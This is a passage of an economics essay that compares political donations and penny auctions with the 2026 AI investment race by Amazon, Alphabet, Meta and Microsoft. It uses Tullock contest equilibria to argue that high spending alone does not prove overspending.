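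Legal limits don't explain the gap. Companies and unions give through political action committees, and only 4% of these committees' contributions to congressional candidates were at or near the maximum. Two-fifths of the 500 largest American companies had no committee. Interest groups spent about ten times as much on lobbying, roughly $3 billion in 1997 and 1998, but that was still tiny compared with a federal budget of about $2 trillion a year.

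Ansolabehere and colleagues' explanation is that contributions buy very little. They reviewed nearly 40 studies of votes in Congress and found that, in three out of four cases, contributions had no significant effect or were associated with less support. In their own analysis of the House of Representatives, contributions had no detectable effect when they compared each legislator's votes over time. In contest terms, decisiveness is close to zero, so equilibrium spending is too.

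"Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" argues that most people give to campaigns because they enjoy taking part or support a cause. The average individual donor gave about $115. In elections for governor, campaign spending rose roughly in proportion to personal income, but state government spending had no separate effect. If the joy of winning also depends on a person's income rather than the size of the prize, it would add little to spending in a race for hundreds of billions of dollars.

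Pay-to-bid auctions, also called penny auctions, look much more like the laboratory results. Each bid costs a nonrefundable fee and adds time to a countdown. The last bidder when the countdown ends can buy the item, usually at a low price. In equilibrium, unless the auction ends almost at once, each bid is worth on average exactly what it costs, so bidders together pay what the item is worth.

*The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions* (Augenblick, 2016) examined 166,000 auctions held on the website Swoopo between 2005 and 2009. On average, bidders paid 51% more than the goods were worth. In more than 2,000 auctions for cash, where nobody could have been mistaken about the prize's value, they paid 204% of it. These bidders had chosen to take part and were spending their own money, so the result can't be explained by people being careless with money an experimenter gave them.

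The longer an auction lasted, the worse the bids became. Late in an auction, people paid 75 cents for a chance worth 18 to 24 cents. Someone who had placed only a few bids had more than a 10% chance of leaving after the next one, compared with less than 1% for someone who had placed hundreds. The effect remained when Augenblick compared the same person's behaviour at different levels of past spending, so differences in persistence between people could explain only part of it. Augenblick concludes that the sunk cost fallacy was a major cause, and that joy of winning and a taste for risk also contributed. Experience removed nearly all of the fallacy, and the most experienced bidders made a small profit.

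Money has much more effect in a penny auction than in politics, because a bid always puts the bidder in the lead, whereas a donation barely changes a legislator's vote. Firms in an industry can also rely on one another to donate, since a subsidy helps them all, but a bidder can't rely on anyone else to bid.

The researchers also measured the prizes differently. Augenblick could look up an item's retail price, but Ansolabehere and colleagues had to use the total value of a policy, much of which might have existed without any contributions. Donors may therefore have been competing for far less than the sums in the table.

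The AI race resembles a penny auction in that more computing power usually makes a better model, and companies can see when a rival has moved ahead. But AI companies employ people to analyse their investments, while Swoopo's typical customer was not a professional.

### What the largest companies are spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on buildings, equipment and other long-lasting assets in the third quarter of 2026. That was 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

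| Company | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Not all of this spending is for AI, since Amazon's figure includes robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). But if spending kept growing by 84% a year, it would quadruple in little more than two years. Even if AI was once as underfunded as Jones and Williams estimate research in general to be, growth at this pace could soon remove the shortfall.

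Amazon (2026) reported third-quarter sales of $201.9 billion, up 12%, with sales at its cloud-computing business up 39.3%. Its capital spending in the quarter was $75.9 billion, according to a Chinese-language account of its investor call (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*). That is about 1.6 times the cloud business's sales of $46 billion. Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026) reports that Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion in cash over the previous 12 months, but its investments exceeded that by $42.4 billion.

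Meta (2026) reported that its quarterly revenue rose 26% to $64.6 billion, while its costs rose 68% and its operating profit fell 37% to $13.0 billion. AI was only part of the reason, because Meta also had to pay billions of dollars in legal settlements (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*).

Alphabet and Microsoft also reported strong growth in their cloud businesses, according to *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026). But *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the five largest technology companies are now spending more than their operations bring in.

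### Executives' confidence and investors' doubts

Executives have defended the spending. In July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. In October 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that "the opportunity remains extraordinary" and, according to 鲍, that Amazon had to invest to keep its lead. He expects Amazon's cloud business to bring in over $1 trillion a year within five to ten years. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said "our investments are paying off", although its operating profit had just fallen by more than a third.

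The lottery contest gives Pichai's argument some support, because a player loses less by overspending than by underspending by the same proportion. A company that is unsure how much to spend therefore has a reason to err on the high side, and this sensible caution can look like overspending. But if two companies competing for a prize of 100 both spend 37.5 instead of 25 for this reason, each company's expected gain falls from 25 to 12.5.

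Amazon also has customers who have already committed to buy, with $578 billion in outstanding orders for its cloud business, according to 鲍. Building a data centre to fill a signed order is closer to ordinary investment than to buying a lottery ticket, although the order is only as reliable as the customer. An order from an AI developer that is itself losing money in the race only shifts the risk.

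Investors were less confident in the autumn of 2026. Amazon's shares fell 7% in after-hours trading when it published its results, and D'Innocenzio reports that investors were worried about how much cash it was using. Alphabet's shares fell sharply after it reported weaker growth than analysts had expected and said it had spent more than $51 billion on property and equipment in the quarter. These falls don't show investors' views on AI alone, because Amazon had also given a cautious forecast for holiday sales. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, described demand for AI as hot and the spending on it as "monstrous".

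Investors could be right to dislike the spending even if no company spends more than the equilibrium predicts. In the equilibrium of a two-player all-pay auction, neither player can expect to gain anything, so shareholders of both companies would be better off without the race. Share prices are also an unreliable guide to what research is worth to society. Lucking and colleagues found that research by firms with similar technology appeared to raise a firm's market value about 50% more during the dot-com boom than at other times, a difference they attribute to investors' enthusiasm.

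### Why high spending does not prove overspending

Outsiders can see roughly what AI companies spend, but they can't calculate equilibrium spending because they can't see what each company thinks winning is worth or how much an extra billion would improve its chances.

Suppose that four identical companies each spend $180 billion, close to the average forecast for 2026, in a contest of Tullock's type. With decisiveness *r*, equilibrium spending for each of *n* companies is

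*r* · (*n* − 1) · *v* / *n*²

which for four companies is 0.1875 · *r* · *v*. The table compares the same $180 billion with equilibrium spending for two values of the prize and two levels of decisiveness.

| Value of the prize | Decisiveness | Equilibrium spending each | Spending of $180 billion each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 billion | 1 | $112.5 billion | 60% too high |
| $2 trillion | 1 | $375 billion | 52% too low |
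| $600 billion | 0.5 | $56 billion | 220% too high |
| $2 trillion | 0.5 | $187.5 billion | 4% too low |

An executive who believes the prize is $2 trillion would consider the $180 billion cautious, while an investor who believes the prize is $600 billion would consider the same spending reckless. They could agree on every published figure and still disagree about whether the company was overspending. The laboratory median of 72% can't show which of them is right, because it measures how far people depart from an equilibrium level of spending that the experimenter already knows.

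The $180 billion may also overstate what each company is staking on the race. If a company could recover 60% of its outlay by renting out its computing power, it would be risking only $72 billion. With a prize of $600 billion and a decisiveness of 1, that is well below the equilibrium of $112.5 billion. But if its rivals had also built too much capacity, rents would fall and it would recover less.

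The race may not have a single winner either. Jassy expects six to eight AI models of similar quality to coexist within two or three years, with most companies using several of them. Amazon sells access to many developers' models, so it could profit whichever of them led. Its gains may depend more on how much computing power customers buy than on who builds the best model.

Companies' own plans would be better evidence of waste than their total spending. If four companies each planned to win half the market, at least two would have to be wrong, perhaps through overconfidence. If a company's internal forecasts showed that it would earn more by spending less, whatever its rivals did, it would be overspending by its own standards. Companies rarely publish forecasts in enough detail for outsiders to check for either problem.

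Heavy losses would not prove, even in hindsight, that the spending was waste. In the equilibrium of a two-player all-pay auction, the players together spend more than the prize half the time. AI companies could therefore together spend more than the market ever earns them, even if none of them spent more than the equilibrium strategy allows.
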